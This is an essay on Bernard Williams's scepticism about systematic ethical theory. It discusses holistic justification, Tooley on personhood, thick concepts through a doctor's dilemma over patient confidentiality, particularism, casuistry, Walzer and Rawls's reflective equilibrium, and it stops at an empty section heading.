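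Relying on fewer unsupported practices can raise the risk of being wrong about everything, even though, as a theorist might object, each such practice is a risk. Suppose, for illustration, that each has a nine in ten chance of being sound. A person who rests her whole ethical life on one practice has a one in ten chance of being wrong about everything. If she relies on five independent practices, each governing a fifth of her ethical life, the chance that at least one is unsound is about 41 per cent (1 − 0.9⁵), but the chance that all five are unsound is one in a hundred thousand. On average, nine tenths of her ethical life is sound either way. Relying on one practice gives her a better chance of getting everything right, but a far greater chance of getting everything wrong. The practices are also unlikely to have equal chances of being sound, since most people are surer that they should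 not kill a newborn than that welfare is the only thing that counts.

A definite drawback of having several principles rather than one is that they can conflict, as the householder's promise and the strangers' hunger did.

### Repairing the ship at sea

Philosophers once hoped to rest the whole structure of knowledge on a favoured class of statements, such as reports of immediate experience, a project known as foundationalism. Williams says that a holistic model has now generally replaced it (p. 113). On that model, people can question, justify or adjust some of their beliefs while keeping others constant, but they cannot question all of them at once or justify all of them from almost nothing. He borrows the Austrian philosopher Otto Neurath's image of repairing a ship at sea. The sailors have no dry dock, so they can replace a rotten plank only while standing on other planks.

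For example, suppose the householder starts with the five beliefs about promises in the table and revises two of them, one at a time.

| Belief | First revision | Second revision |
|---|---|---|
| People ought to keep their promises. | Fixed and used | Fixed and used |
| Breaking a promise is wrong because the other person has relied on it. | Fixed and used | Revised |
| A promise to a child binds less than a promise to an adult. | Revised | Fixed in its new form |
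| A promise obtained by a lie does not bind. | Fixed but not used | Fixed but not used |
| A promise gives way if keeping it would cost a life. | Fixed but not used | Fixed but not used |

A woman has promised a boy twenty pounds to mow her lawn, but she is inclined to give him only half because he is a child. Then she learns that he turned down another job to do it and has been counting on the money all week. She believes that breaking a promise is wrong because the other person has relied on it. The boy's age makes no difference to that, so she concludes that a promise to a child binds just as much as one to an adult. She has used her belief about reliance without testing it, and if that belief is mistaken, her new belief about children loses its support.

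Some months later she comes to doubt this explanation. She once promised a dying neighbour that she would look after his roses. He made no plans that depended on her answer, and he will never know what she does. Yet she is sure that she ought to look after them, because she said she would. Reliance can't be the whole explanation, so she decides that breaking a promise is wrong because a promise gives the other person a claim, whether or not he relies on it. She then has to reconsider the case of the boy, since her belief about children rested on the explanation she has given up. She can keep that belief, because she gave the boy a claim too, but her reason for it has changed.

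Her beliefs about lies and about saving a life played no part in this, so they are no better supported than when she started. She also has not asked whether promises bind at all, although she relied on that belief both times. The other four are little help in testing it, because they would have no point if promises did not bind. She would have to draw on beliefs from elsewhere, perhaps about trust or about what it would be like to live among people whose word meant nothing.

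This approach faces the standard objections to coherentism, the view that a belief is justified by its fit with a person's other beliefs. If beliefs support only one another, their support seems circular. A set of beliefs can also fit together and be false, as the statements in a well-constructed novel do, and two sets that contradict each other can be equally coherent. For example, a slave-owner's beliefs about property, natural inferiority and the will of God might fit together as well as an abolitionist's beliefs.

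Williams is not committed to coherentism here, because his claim is about how people revise their beliefs, and it does not follow that beliefs are true because they fit together. The householder came to her view of children by learning something about a particular boy, not by making her beliefs more consistent. The slave-owner's beliefs include claims about what slaves are like, and other people can find out that those claims are false. The objections still have some force, because if two people agree about the facts and each has a consistent set of ethical beliefs, they cannot use the holistic model to tell which of them is right.

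### How much justification a practice needs

Someone who has given up the linear model can still hope that each practice has a reason, even if no single reason supports them all. (Everyone in a village has a mother, but they need not all have the same mother.) The linear model rules out a reason for every practice. People have a limited number of practices, so if each rests on another, anyone who traces the reasons far enough must return to a practice she has already passed. On the holistic model, she can accept that. She may explain promising partly by the value of trust, and the value of trust partly by what people can do together once they can rely on promises.

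In ethics, though, Williams thinks we can expect to meet even this requirement only if we take it in a very undemanding way (p. 114). We may be able to show that a practice fits with other practices in a way that makes social and psychological sense. He leaves the details open, but some are easy to supply for the fetus and the newborn. People name a newborn, hold it and show it to its grandparents, and they bury it if it dies. Parents who thought of its life as optional would find it hard to give it years of exhausting care. Treating birth as a great change is therefore not an isolated quirk, since much of family life would have to change if people stopped doing so. This doesn't prove that killing a newborn is worse than killing an early fetus.

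We may lack a justification that would satisfy somebody outside the practice. Smyth, in *The inevitability of inauthenticity*, suggests that a person takes an outside view by imagining someone who shares many of her dispositions but lacks the one in question, and trying to justify it to him. If she is loyal to an old friend, the imagined outsider doesn't share her affection for the friend or their history, so telling him what the friend deserves will not move him. She has to appeal to something else he values, such as the good that loyal people do. Smyth calls this kind of justification indirect. It may persuade the outsider that loyalty is a good thing to have, but it can't show that this friend deserves it.

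Smyth points out that ordinary people, not only philosophers, take an outside view when they ask what would happen if everyone acted in a certain way. He also argues that Williams's own philosophy is open to the problem Williams finds in other people's theories, because any reflection from outside a commitment can weaken it. That seems right about the undemanding kind of justification. A bereaved mother who hears that mourning infants helps to hold families together has not learned why her child's death matters. If that explanation were all she had, she would be worse off than before.

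Williams thinks some practices are so close to our experience that the reasons they give us carry more weight than anything we could say in defence of the practices themselves. In his commentary on the book, Moore cites Williams's remark in "Conflicts of Values" that "You can't kill that, it's a child" is more convincing as a reason than anything one could offer to show that it is a reason. Suppose a contractualist derives the wrongness of killing a child from rules that nobody could reasonably reject. Most people are surer that the killing is wrong than that the contractualist's formula is true, so the derivation does little to increase their confidence. If anything, it gives them some reason to think better of the formula.

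### Michael Tooley on persons

The philosopher Michael Tooley defended a different view of infants in an essay and a 1983 book, both titled *Abortion and Infanticide*. Williams reports that Tooley makes "person" the concept that matters in questions about killing. On this view, we owe certain duties only to persons, and newborn infants are not yet persons and the senile no longer are.

Williams is scornful of this, but there is a serious case for it. People who permit early abortion and condemn infanticide should be able to say what has changed in between. Many will say that a fetus has no awareness of itself and no idea of a future, but the same is true of a newborn. Williams accepts that a sufficient reason in one case is sufficient in another, so people who give this reason must either withdraw it or accept infanticide. Birth changes where a child is and how it breathes, and it is hard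 to see how that alone could turn a permissible killing into a grave wrong. Nor has everyone shared our certainty about newborns. Locke reports that the Greeks and Romans abandoned infants to die without pity or remorse, and a defender of Tooley can ask why our feelings should be better evidence than theirs. A theory based on persons at least explains what is bad about killing, and it would apply to any creature with the right capacities.

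Williams replies that the concept of a person is deceptive. It stands for characteristics that nearly all come in degrees, such as responsibility, self-consciousness and the capacity for reflection, but "person" looks like the name of a type of creature, like "badger", as if everything either were one or weren't. A theorist who says that we owe a duty only to persons is therefore talking about human beings who pass some mark on a scale, and a mark that suits one purpose may not suit another. If a person must have full moral responsibility, the lowest age traditionally proposed is seven. Yet anybody who has lived with a six-year-old, or even a two-year-old, has vivid reasons for thinking of them as persons. Williams notes that not even Tooley thinks we may kill children of these ages.

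A defender of Tooley can answer the objection about degrees by picking one capacity and setting a threshold for deciding whom we may kill, with a different threshold for responsibility. Adulthood also comes in degrees, and the law sets it at a particular age. The everyday distinction between an early fetus and a newborn has unclear cases too, because one develops gradually into the other. Williams avoids those cases by choosing examples from either end of that development.

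Williams has a stronger reply on page 115, where he asks how anyone could discover the weaknesses of a theoretical concept except by comparing it with the everyday distinctions it is meant to replace. We know that seven would be the wrong age below which to permit killing because we know six-year-olds. A theorist who lowers the age until six-year-olds are protected is using ordinary convictions to correct his theory. He then has to explain why he lets conviction correct it for two-year-olds and not for newborns. Tooley's defender will say that a two-year-old has some sense of itself and a newborn has none. But he can't assume that only a creature with such a sense can have a claim on us not to kill it, because people who reject infanticide deny this. His argument does work against people who defend abortion by pointing to the fetus's lack of self-awareness, but not against those who never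 gave that reason. Williams's example depends on there being many people in the second group.

### Objections to the argument

A philosopher can defend a general test without believing in foundations. A utilitarian may accept her principle because it fits well with everything else she believes, and Rawls's method of adjusting principles and judgements to each other does not start from nothing. The case against the linear model therefore leaves her theory standing, and Williams does not claim to have refuted it. He says that if theory turns out to be a product of reason, this will not be because every reason requires a reason (p. 115). A utilitarian who accepts the holistic model has to recommend her principle as one belief among others, with no special authority just because it is general, so she can no longer call people irrational for not adopting it.

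Thomas finds foundationalism in Williams's own book, which begins by asking whether Aristotle or Kant could justify ethical life from the ground up. He thinks this is more than a way of presenting the issues. If several ethical outlooks can be reasonable, something has to keep that variety from becoming the disorder that Alasdair MacIntyre described in *After Virtue* (1981), and a rational foundation would have done so. Thomas allows that Williams could attribute the foundationalist assumption to the traditions he was examining. That defence is good enough, since one can examine a proposed foundation without relying on it. But it does not explain what holds a varied ethical life together, and so far Williams has offered only the social and psychological connections among its practices.

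The comparison with science creates another difficulty, because physics is highly systematic even though physicists revise some beliefs while holding others fixed, as the holistic model describes. A holist in ethics could therefore still aim at a system. Williams needs a separate reason for thinking that ethics is different, and on page 111 he says that ethical thought should help us construct a world in which we can have a social, cultural and personal life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to him the related view that ethical life is too untidy for any systematic moral theory to capture. A utilitarian may reply that the movements of the planets also looked untidy until somebody found the right theory. But people have to live by an ethical theory, which isn't true of planets and astronomy. An astronomer can also check a new concept against observations, whereas a philosopher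 who wants to replace "child" with "person" has to show people that the change would help them to live, and they can judge that only by the concerns they already have. These differences are a reason to doubt that ethics will become systematic, but they don't prove that it can't.

Even if we can't question all our beliefs at once, we may still be able to question each in turn, as a crew at sea might replace every plank of their ship one at a time. Williams can agree, because he doesn't need any belief to be exempt. But a defender of general tests must then question her own standard too. She takes it for granted while she uses it to examine her other beliefs. When she examines the standard itself, she must either use it to judge itself or judge it by other beliefs. If she judges it by other beliefs, it is no longer the one standard by which she judges all the rest. She might answer that it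 is still what makes beliefs correct, whatever she uses to check it. That position is coherent, but it means that her confidence in the standard depends on beliefs she was hoping to test with it.

Questioning beliefs one by one can also fail to expose false ones, which should worry Williams. Suppose the householder falsely believes that children don't mind when adults cheat them, and that children who complain about it are only copying adults. If she questions only the first belief, she won't count any complaint as evidence against it, because she still holds the second. If she questions only the second, copying will seem the obvious explanation of the complaints, because she still believes that children don't mind. To find the mistake, she has to suspend both beliefs together and rely on the rest of what she knows about children. The holistic model allows this, since it rules out only questioning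 everything at once, but she may not notice which beliefs support each other.

Finally, a reason that is stronger than anything behind it looks very like a foundation. Thomas reads Williams as holding that some reasons are basic. In one of Williams's best-known examples, a man who can save only one of two people from drowning saves his wife, and "she is my wife" is reason enough, without being derived from a deeper theory. Such reasons differ from traditional foundations, which had to support everything else and be beyond doubt. "It's a child" supports only a small part of ethics, and it may be stronger than every reason for it while still being open to reasons against it. The householder was surer that she should look after the roses than of any explanation of promising, but she would have stopped if her neighbour had left a note releasing her from the promise.

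Many present-day foundationalists, however, claim no more than this. They accept several starting points and admit that any of them could be wrong, so they could accept Williams's basic reasons. He can concede the resemblance, because his objection to theory requires only that there is more than one starting point and that people can question each of them later. The concession doesn't help the utilitarian, whose justifications also have to end somewhere. But Williams can't treat the strength of a conviction as evidence that it is correct. A Roman father who left his daughter outside to die might have found the custom as natural as we find our horror of it, and anyone who wanted to change his mind would have had to start from something else he cared about.

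## How does reflection work when it starts from shared understanding?

Williams builds a method of criticism on the concerns that people already have. He says on pages 116 and 117 that theorists try to represent as many reasons as possible as applications of other reasons, so they look for very general considerations with little content, such as welfare. He thinks people who want to criticise an ethical belief should instead look for as much shared understanding as they can find on the question, and use any ethical idea that makes sense in the discussion and commands some loyalty among the participants.

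People who reflect from shared understanding take a good deal for granted, and Williams accepts that as long as they know they are doing it. They go on living while they reflect, and they have to live by their conclusions afterwards.

Williams thinks our main problem now is that we have too few ethical ideas, and that we need to "cherish as many as we can". Theorists typically assume instead that we have too many and that some will turn out to be mere prejudices. Williams offers almost no argument for his view when he states it, and it is easier to judge with an example.

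### A daughter's question

A retired bus driver has just learned that he has Parkinson's disease, and he asks his doctor to tell nobody for now. A week later his daughter phones the doctor to ask what is wrong with him. She has noticed his hand shaking and is afraid he has a brain tumour. The truth would frighten her less than what she imagines.

The doctor can start from clear cases of what is and isn't betrayal. If she had only the words "right" and "wrong", she could ask whether it would be right to tell the daughter, but she wouldn't know what to look at. A doctor betrays a patient by entertaining dinner guests with his illness, but not by telling the pharmacist what he is taking. The daughter's case is harder because she is neither a dinner guest nor part of the treatment. Williams compares disputes about such concepts with legal disputes over whether some act was theft (p. 96). Lawyers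 disagree about how to decide hard cases, and some give policy a large part in it, but they couldn't have the dispute at all unless they agreed about some central cases.

The doctor also knows how people live together. Patients tell doctors things they would tell nobody else, because they can't get treatment otherwise. Adult children worry about their parents and often look after them, and parents hide illnesses because they dread becoming a burden. She needs this knowledge to understand what her patient is asking for, though none of it is a moral principle.

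The doctor also has concepts such as betrayal, lying, kindness and cowardice, which Williams calls thick. He says that a thick concept is both "world-guided" and "action-guiding" (pp. 140–141). It is world-guided because the facts determine whether it applies. For example, if the father had said that his daughter could know, telling her would not be a betrayal, whatever anyone felt about it. It is action-guiding because, when it applies, people usually have a reason to act or to hold back, though other reasons may outweigh that one. "Wrong" is a thin concept. Someone who hears only that the doctor did something wrong learns that she had a reason not to do it, but not what she did.

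Hare thought that a thick concept could be split into a description and a prescription. "Betrayal", for example, might mean "disclosing what someone told you in confidence", with "and one ought not to do that" attached. A neutral word could then pick out exactly the same acts without condemning them. Williams answers that we have no reason to expect such a word to exist, because how people extend a concept to new cases depends on why they care about it. The neutral description above always seems to need another exception or addition. A friend who lets slip the date of a surprise party has disclosed something told in confidence, but hardly anyone would call it betrayal. A doctor who leaves a patient's file open on her desk and goes out for coffee while his daughter sits there has disclosed nothing in words, but most people would say that she had betrayed him. An outsider can learn to apply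 the word correctly without sharing our concern about trust, but he has to grasp in imagination what that concern is. Nobody has shown that Hare could never finish adding clauses to his description, but he would be using his understanding of trust to decide which ones to add.

### What the doctor questions and what could change her mind

The doctor continues to believe that her patient decides who hears about his illness, that she must not lie, and that his daughter's fear matters, but she questions how much a confidence covers. At first she thinks she can keep it by not naming the disease, so she is tempted to say only that it isn't a tumour. Then she imagines the daughter asking whether it is a stroke, and then whether it is Parkinson's. If she denies the first and declines to answer the second, she has effectively told the daughter that it is Parkinson's. She concludes that keeping the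 confidence means not answering questions of this sort at all.

That leaves a frightened woman with nothing, which is unkind. So the doctor explains that she never discusses one member of a family with another, and urges the daughter to ask her father. With the daughter's permission, the doctor then rings him, tells him what his daughter has been imagining, and asks him to think again. The doctor might have missed this option if she had asked only whether to tell the daughter.

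If the daughter still objects, the doctor can ask her how she would feel if her father rang to ask about her own health and got an answer. Williams has this kind of argument in mind, because it relies on what both women already understand about trust and doesn't require either of them to accept a theory of privacy first.

New facts could change the verdict. Perhaps the father meant his old colleagues when he said "nobody", and assumed his daughter would know. Telling her would then not break his confidence. Or perhaps he drives his grandson to school every morning, his reactions have become dangerously slow, and he refuses to stop. The doctor would still break a confidence by warning the daughter, but the boy's safety would be a strong enough reason to do so. Or suppose the disease is Huntington's, which each child of an affected parent has an even chance of inheriting, and the daughter is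 trying to have a baby. Thoughtful doctors who share the same concepts might disagree about whether to tell her.

The case somewhat supports the claim that we have too few ethical ideas, since each of the doctor's concepts helped her notice something she could otherwise have overlooked. But having more concepts also makes it easier to find one that suits us. A doctor who merely hates awkward conversations can call her silence discretion, which is the sort of self-deception Nussbaum hoped theory would prevent. A colleague might prevent it just as well by asking whether the silence was discretion or cowardice, but only if people still use both words seriously, and Williams fears that reflection can itself drive thick concepts out of use.

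### The theorists' methods

An act utilitarian would add up the effects of telling the daughter the truth. With invented numbers, suppose that the truth would spare her 12 units of distress. Her father would lose 20 if he found out that the doctor had told her, and there is a one in four chance of that, so the expected loss is 5. If word got round the town, other patients would stop confiding in their doctors, a loss of 300. If the chance of that is one in fifty, the expected loss is 6, telling has a net benefit of 12 − 5 − 6 = 1, and the doctor should tell. If the chance is one in thirty, the expected loss is 10 and telling does net harm of 3. Nobody answering a telephone could know which chance was correct. The father's request, like the householder's promise, counts only through its effects. Some utilitarians do count getting what one wants as part of welfare, and they would include a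 loss for him even if he never found out. An indirect utilitarian would tell the doctor to keep confidences firmly and not calculate. She would then be back with the ordinary concept, but Williams's worries about holding it for utilitarian reasons would apply.

A contractualist can stay closer to the doctor's own thinking. In *Thickness and Theory*, Scanlon (2003) explains the duty to keep promises by general principles about how we may behave once we have led others to expect something of us, and he asks which of these principles it would be reasonable to reject. The principles apply even when nobody has promised anything, so they would cover a doctor whose patients simply rely on her silence. Patients have a strong objection to any principle that lets doctors inform worried relatives, because they would have to choose between treatment and privacy. Relatives can object that a stricter principle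 leaves them in fear, but that objection is weaker when they can ask the patient themselves. A woman who may be about to pass on Huntington's disease has a much stronger objection to the stricter principle.

The contractualist and the doctor agree about the bus driver, and they draw on much of the same knowledge. This bears on an objection that Samuel Scheffler raised in a review of Williams's book and that Scanlon repeats. The objection is that ethical theories use many concepts with substantial factual content, such as well-being, consent and the right to privacy. If thickness is a matter of factual content, it comes in degrees, and these concepts have a good deal of it too.

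The objection succeeds against any suggestion that theorists work with "right" and "wrong" alone. Scanlon thinks the more important contrast is in the values a concept carries, and that thin concepts are thin because the ethical ideas in them are abstract. He still thinks theorists can do a lot with them. He expects that "murder" and "lie" can be explained in much the same way as promising, and he notes that people who accept his explanation of promising can go on making promises and talking about them as before. He doesn't think every concept can be explained this way. Someone may keep his word because breaking it would be dishonourable, and honour may have more to do with an ideal of character than with what we owe one another. Scanlon is content to let such concepts stand on their own, provided they don't conflict with the values behind right and wrong.

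This is far from the theory Williams attacks. The remaining disagreement is about which supports the other, the principle or the judgment about a particular case. A contractualist derives the wrongness of the betrayal from his principles, whereas the doctor would judge the principles by whether they condemn the betrayal, as most people would judge them by whether they condemn killing a child. Both methods give the same verdict about the bus driver, so that case can't settle the disagreement.

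In *Is Philosophy Ethically Limited?*, McGinn makes the related objection that rejecting theories that oversimplify doesn't mean rejecting all theory, since a theory can combine rules and consequences. He is right if "theory" means any organised account of what matters in ethics. Williams uses the word more narrowly, so part of their disagreement is only about what the word means.

Scanlon reports that Williams, in later essays, described someone who is good at this kind of reflection, an adviser who sees your situation better than you do and can show you that your plan would be cowardly or a betrayal. Williams found it chilling to think of life-and-death decisions in a hospital being made by someone whose only qualification was a doctorate in moral philosophy. Scanlon suspects that the comparison is unfair, because it assumes that only the adviser has good judgement. He also says that an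 adviser who shows you something new about what makes an act a betrayal has begun to do what Scanlon would call theory. The doctor made a small discovery of this kind when she saw that a string of honest denials could give away a secret. It improved her grasp of one concept, and she didn't need a standard for all the others to make it.

Scanlon's best point is that a concept's content is a virtue only if it is the right content. Concepts that presuppose racist views are thick, and people have been loyal to them. Williams acknowledges that no traditional distinction is beyond criticism, but his advice to cherish as many ethical ideas as we can always needs that qualification.

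### Judging a new case without a rule

The doctor has never met exactly this situation before. If she can judge it, Williams says, she must have learned something from earlier cases, but it need not be a principle she could state (p. 97). Asked for one, she might say that doctors shouldn't tell relatives too much, but she would still have to judge how much is too much. Aristotle thought that people with a similar upbringing share an ability to see certain cases as alike, and that this ability doesn't depend on an underlying rule.

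McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, argues that someone can apply the same concept from one case to the next without being able to say what rule she is following. Many philosophers suspect that her judgements must then be arbitrary, but McDowell thinks this suspicion rests on a mistake about rules. He begins from Aristotle's remark that the best generalisations about how to behave hold only for the most part. He says that no code, however carefully written, could fully capture our moral outlook, because cases would turn up in which applying it mechanically struck us as wrong, even if we had not changed our minds.

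McDowell then borrows an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein. A teacher tells a pupil to start from 2 and keep adding 2. The pupil continues correctly to 1000, then writes 1004, 1008, sure that he is going on in the same way. Everything he did up to 1000, including saying "I'm adding 2 each time", was consistent with this. We are confident that ordinary pupils will write 1002, and we are right to be. But we tend to explain our confidence by imagining that the rule has become a kind of clockwork in the pupil's mind, and nothing he has done so far could show that the clockwork was there. McDowell thinks our confidence rests instead on people sharing a sense of what is similar to what, along with many interests and responses. He quotes the American philosopher Stanley Cavell, who found this vision terrifying. We would like something firmer to keep us applying rules in the same way.

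If even arithmetic depends on a shared sense of similarity, the doctor's judgement is no worse for depending on one openly. Her training relied on such a sense too. As a student she learned not to talk about patients in the lift, not to leave notes lying about, and to tell the pharmacist what he needed to know, with some explanation of why. It is remarkable that people can learn to judge cases they have never seen from so little teaching. McDowell observes that it would be no less remarkable if the student had guessed, from those few examples, a universal formula that none of her teachers could state.

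McDowell also describes what a kind person does when two of her concerns conflict. She can't simply be gentle with everybody's feelings, because sometimes what matters is that somebody else has a right. To be really kind, she must also be sensitive to what is fair. The doctor knows that the daughter is frightened and that the father asked for silence, and each fact bears on something she cares about. She couldn't rank these concerns in advance in a way that would settle every case, so she has to see which fact is salient here. McDowell adds that for a fully virtuous person the winning reason silences the others, so that they don't count as reasons in that situation. That seems wrong about the doctor, because the daughter's fear still counts after the doctor has decided to say nothing, and it is why she rings the father.

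McDowell's argument removes an objection to judging without a rule, but it does not show that there is no rule. To show that, he relies on the claim that any code would always turn out to have exceptions, which he thinks obvious to "an unprejudiced eye". A utilitarian will reply that when her principle strikes people as wrong in some cases, the people may be mistaken. The comparison with arithmetic is also imperfect, because pupils told to add 2 almost never write 1004 after 1000, whereas people with much the same upbringing often disagree about ethics. When arguments run out in a hard case, McDowell says, we find ourselves saying "Don't you see?" He insists that argument can still help, since a well-chosen description of the case or a reminder of the point of a concept will sometimes persuade the other person. But both sides can say "Don't you see?", and he has no independent way of telling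 which of them sees the case correctly.

Williams makes the weaker claim that our capacity to see ethical likenesses goes beyond anything we can adequately put into words, and he warns followers of Wittgenstein against concluding that nothing explains this capacity (p. 98). A psychologist might one day explain how the doctor does it, but the explanation need not be that she unconsciously consults a rule.

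### Reasons that change sides

The British philosopher Jonathan Dancy defends a more radical view, particularism, on which sound moral judgement doesn't depend on moral principles at all. It rests on what he calls holism about reasons, the claim that a fact can count in favour of an act in one case and count for nothing, or even against the act, in another. The daughter's devotion to her father is normally a reason to tell her about his illness. But if he is hiding it because he knows she would give up her job and move in with him, her devotion is a reason to keep quiet.

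A defender of principles can answer that the doctor has described the reason carelessly. On this view, the reason for telling the daughter is that she would be glad to know and would not be harmed by knowing, and that always counts in favour of telling. The two sides disagree about whether reasons like this can always be restated so that they count the same way in every case.

Williams's holism, which he illustrated with Neurath's ship, is about how people justify their beliefs. It doesn't imply Dancy's holism, and Dancy's doesn't imply it. A doctor might believe that a patient's request for secrecy always counts in favour of silence, and so reject Dancy's holism, but still defend that belief by how well it fits with everything else she knows about medicine. A particularist might think that he simply sees what each case requires, without support from his other beliefs. So an objection to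 Dancy's holism need not be an objection to Williams's proposal that reflection start from shared understanding, and Williams can let the doctor keep any principles she finds she believes.

McDowell is closer to Dancy here. In *Categorical Moral Requirements*, Bakhurst (2022) finds a particularist ethos in McDowell's work. He also defends McDowell against the charge that moral reasons, as McDowell conceives them, are incomplete until someone grounds them in pure practical reason, as Kant tried to do. If Bakhurst is right, "he asked me not to tell anyone" can be a complete reason to keep a secret without that grounding.

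### Casuistry

The doctor's way of working resembles casuistry, a much older practice that flourished in the Catholic tradition. Casuists start from central cases of an ethical concept and argue about whether a new case is sufficiently like them. A casuist would treat the dinner party as a clear betrayal and the pharmacist as a clear case of no betrayal, and ask what makes the difference. He might answer that the pharmacist learns about the illness for the patient's benefit. He would then ask for whose benefit the daughter wants to know. Her case is closer to the dinner party if she mainly wants to calm her own fears, and closer to the pharmacist if she is about to take over her father's medicines.

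This is rational argument, and casuists can do it well or badly. Williams thinks "casuistry" deservedly became an insult because people used the technique deviously. His main reservation, though, is that the stock of thick concepts differs between cultures, changes over time and is open to criticism (p. 96). In a society that treated illness as the whole family's business, a doctor who spoke to the patient alone would be guilty of a sort of desertion. A casuist there could reason just as carefully from the clear cases and conclude that the daughter must be told at once.

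Casuists who make their technique the basis of ethics therefore have to say why we should start from one set of concepts rather than another. They may appeal to human nature, in which case they need a theory of it. They may appeal to divine command, which Williams thinks explains nothing by itself. Or they may admit that these are simply the concepts we have inherited. He thinks those who give this last answer face an important truth, but must go on to say how we might criticise our inheritance. His own proposal gives him the same obligation. He differs from the casuists mainly in treating the concepts themselves as open to discussion, so a doctor may ask whether her profession's idea of confidence is a good one as well as whether it covers this telephone call.

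### Walzer on interpretation

The American political theorist Michael Walzer developed a similar view for politics at almost the same time. *Interpretation and Social Criticism* (Walzer, 1985) describes three paths in moral philosophy. Some philosophers hope to discover moral truths, as a prophet receives the law. Others hope to invent a morality by designing a procedure that everyone could accept. Walzer prefers a third path, interpreting the morality we already have, much as a judge looks for meaning in a tangle of laws and precedents.

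Walzer is unimpressed by moral discovery, because secular philosophers tend to return with things we already knew. Thomas Nagel, for example, steps back from every particular point of view and finds that we should not be indifferent to the suffering of others. To question moral invention, Walzer imagines travellers from different cultures who meet in outer space, temporarily forget their own values, and agree on rules for living together. He thinks they would probably design something like a Hilton hotel. The rules might suit them very well during their stay, but he sees no reason why they should have to live by them at home. He grants that exiles and refugees badly need hotels, but says they usually want another home in the end.

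In Walzer's account, people who begin by asking what is the right thing to do soon ask narrower questions. An argument about fairness in jobs becomes one about what a career is, which talents should count and what equal opportunity requires. Similarly, the doctor starts by asking whether to tell the daughter and ends up asking what counts as keeping a confidence among people who think of doctors and families as we do.

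Walzer disagrees with the conservative philosopher Michael Oakeshott, who wanted to follow up only the hints contained in customs and everyday arrangements. Walzer says people also explain and justify what they do, using general terms such as liberty and equality. This helps with Scheffler's objection. If general principles belong to what people share, the doctor can use them, and she can appeal to a hospital's public promise of equal respect for every patient as much as to the word "betrayal". Williams advised looking for considerations with more content, and he objects to giving general ones authority over everything else, but his proposal doesn't require anyone to give them up.

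Walzer's model critic belongs to the society she criticises and argues with its other members from principles they recognise, as Gandhi did in India and Orwell in Britain. He contrasts this connected critic with an imperial judge who arrives in a colony with universal principles and no other interest in the place. Suppose doctors at a hospital routinely discuss a wife's illness with her husband, but never a husband's illness with his wife. A connected critic can point out that the hospital already claims to keep its patients' confidences, and that these wives are patients too. Ronald Dworkin objected that without a correct moral theory people will never agree which interpretation is best. Walzer replies that people also disagree about what the theories mean. Fourteen years after Rawls published his principle that inequalities must benefit the worst off, readers were still arguing about how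 much equality it required.

He also claims that the existing morality has authority over us because we are the moral beings we are only through it. This inference is too quick, because a woman who grew up in a strict sect may owe her whole conscience to it, including the honesty that makes her leave. Scanlon makes a related point about Williams, who sometimes wrote as though people's dispositions were the ultimate support of ethical value. Scanlon agrees that we can't judge anything without relying on some of our values, but he denies that this makes our having them the reason they are good. If someone asks the doctor why she kept quiet, she will say that an old man trusted her and asked her not to tell, not that doctors in her country are disposed to keep quiet.

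## Does reflective equilibrium amount to a general test?

When the doctor decided that keeping a confidence meant refusing to answer a whole class of questions, she adjusted a general belief to fit her judgement about one telephone call. Many moral philosophers do this on a larger scale, adjusting principles and judgements to each other until they fit, and call the result reflective equilibrium. The method starts from convictions people already have, as Williams recommends, yet philosophers often use it to build the kind of theory he distrusts. And if ethical beliefs are correct when they fit together, Williams may have accepted a general test after all.

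### Rawls's procedure of 1951

In ethics the method goes back to the American political philosopher John Rawls. In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, Rawls (1951) asked whether there is a reasonable procedure for deciding, at least in some cases, which of several competing interests should come first. He thought the objectivity of moral knowledge depended on the answer, not on whether values exist as special entities or whether moral codes vary around the world.

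Rawls begins the *Outline* by choosing judges. A competent moral judge has at least normal intelligence, knows the facts of the case, keeps an open mind, watches for his own biases, and can imagine each of the conflicting interests as if it were his own. Rawls doesn't require judges to hold any particular principles, because he wants to use their verdicts as evidence for principles, and the argument would be circular if he had picked the judges for their principles.

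Rawls counts only some of the competent judges' verdicts, which he calls considered judgements. The judge must have nothing to fear or gain from the verdict. The conflict must be real, and preferably of an ordinary kind, and he must have looked into the facts and let everyone concerned put their side. He must feel certain, and other competent judges must have decided similar cases the same way. He must not have reached his verdict by systematically applying ethical principles, though he may have used a common-sense rule, such as that promises ought to be kept.

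The next step is to find principles that reproduce these considered judgements. Rawls calls a set of principles an explication of the judgements if any competent person who applied it to the same cases would reach the same verdict on each. He hoped to cover all considered judgements "with the greatest possible simplicity", so other things being equal he preferred fewer principles.

One reason to accept principles is that they match considered judgements, and Rawls adds three further tests. Competent judges should come to accept the principles after open discussion. The principles should help to settle questions still in dispute, such as the justification of punishment. And when a principle conflicts with a considered judgement, people should sometimes keep the principle and give up the judgement. For example, people often blame others for traits that those others could not have avoided by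 choosing differently, but many withdraw the blame when someone points out that it conflicts with a principle they accept.

Rawls tests his own principles on the Inquisition, which claimed to be protecting people from damnation. Under one of them, nobody may deny one person's claim for the sake of another's unless there is evidence that the two would interfere. There was no evidence that heretics sent other people to hell, so the Inquisition was unjust, as most people now think.

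The procedure helps less with the case of the boy and the lawn. The householder can't be the judge, because she will have to live with the consequences. Her neighbours might qualify, but they disagree, so neither verdict is stable enough to count as a considered judgement. Rawls would have to draw his principles from cases on which competent people agree and hope that those principles also settle this one. He was modest about the prospects and expected ethics to progress "piece by piece".

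### Adjustment in both directions

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls set looser requirements for the starting judgements than he had in 1951. A judgement counts as considered if the person makes it calmly and confidently, wants to get things right, and has no interest of her own at stake. She looks for principles that would systematise these judgements, and where a principle and a judgement conflict, she can change either. In *Reflective equilibrium*, Brun, Betz and Beisbart (2025) describe a "characteristic back and forth" that continues until the principles and judgements agree. Either can be revised at any stage, whereas in Rawls's 1951 account a principle could overturn a judgement only after it had passed the other tests.

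The starting judgements can be general as well as about particular cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* quotes Rawls's 1974 remark that people have considered judgements "at all levels of generality". A judgement in this sense is part of what someone actually thinks, whereas a principle is a proposed way of representing what she thinks. The householder can therefore start from her conviction that promises bind, and anyone defending a theory that contradicted it would have to explain why she should give it up.

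In 1979, Norman Daniels added background theories to the judgements and principles that people try to fit together. In narrow equilibrium, as Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021) explain in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, people fit only their judgements and principles together. In wide equilibrium, the results must also agree with background theories, which people usually hold fixed during the process. These theories might concern how children develop or what makes people trust one another. If the householder has a tidy set of principles on which cheating children does no harm, she is in narrow equilibrium, but she is no longer in wide equilibrium once she considers what psychologists know about children.

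### What Williams accepts

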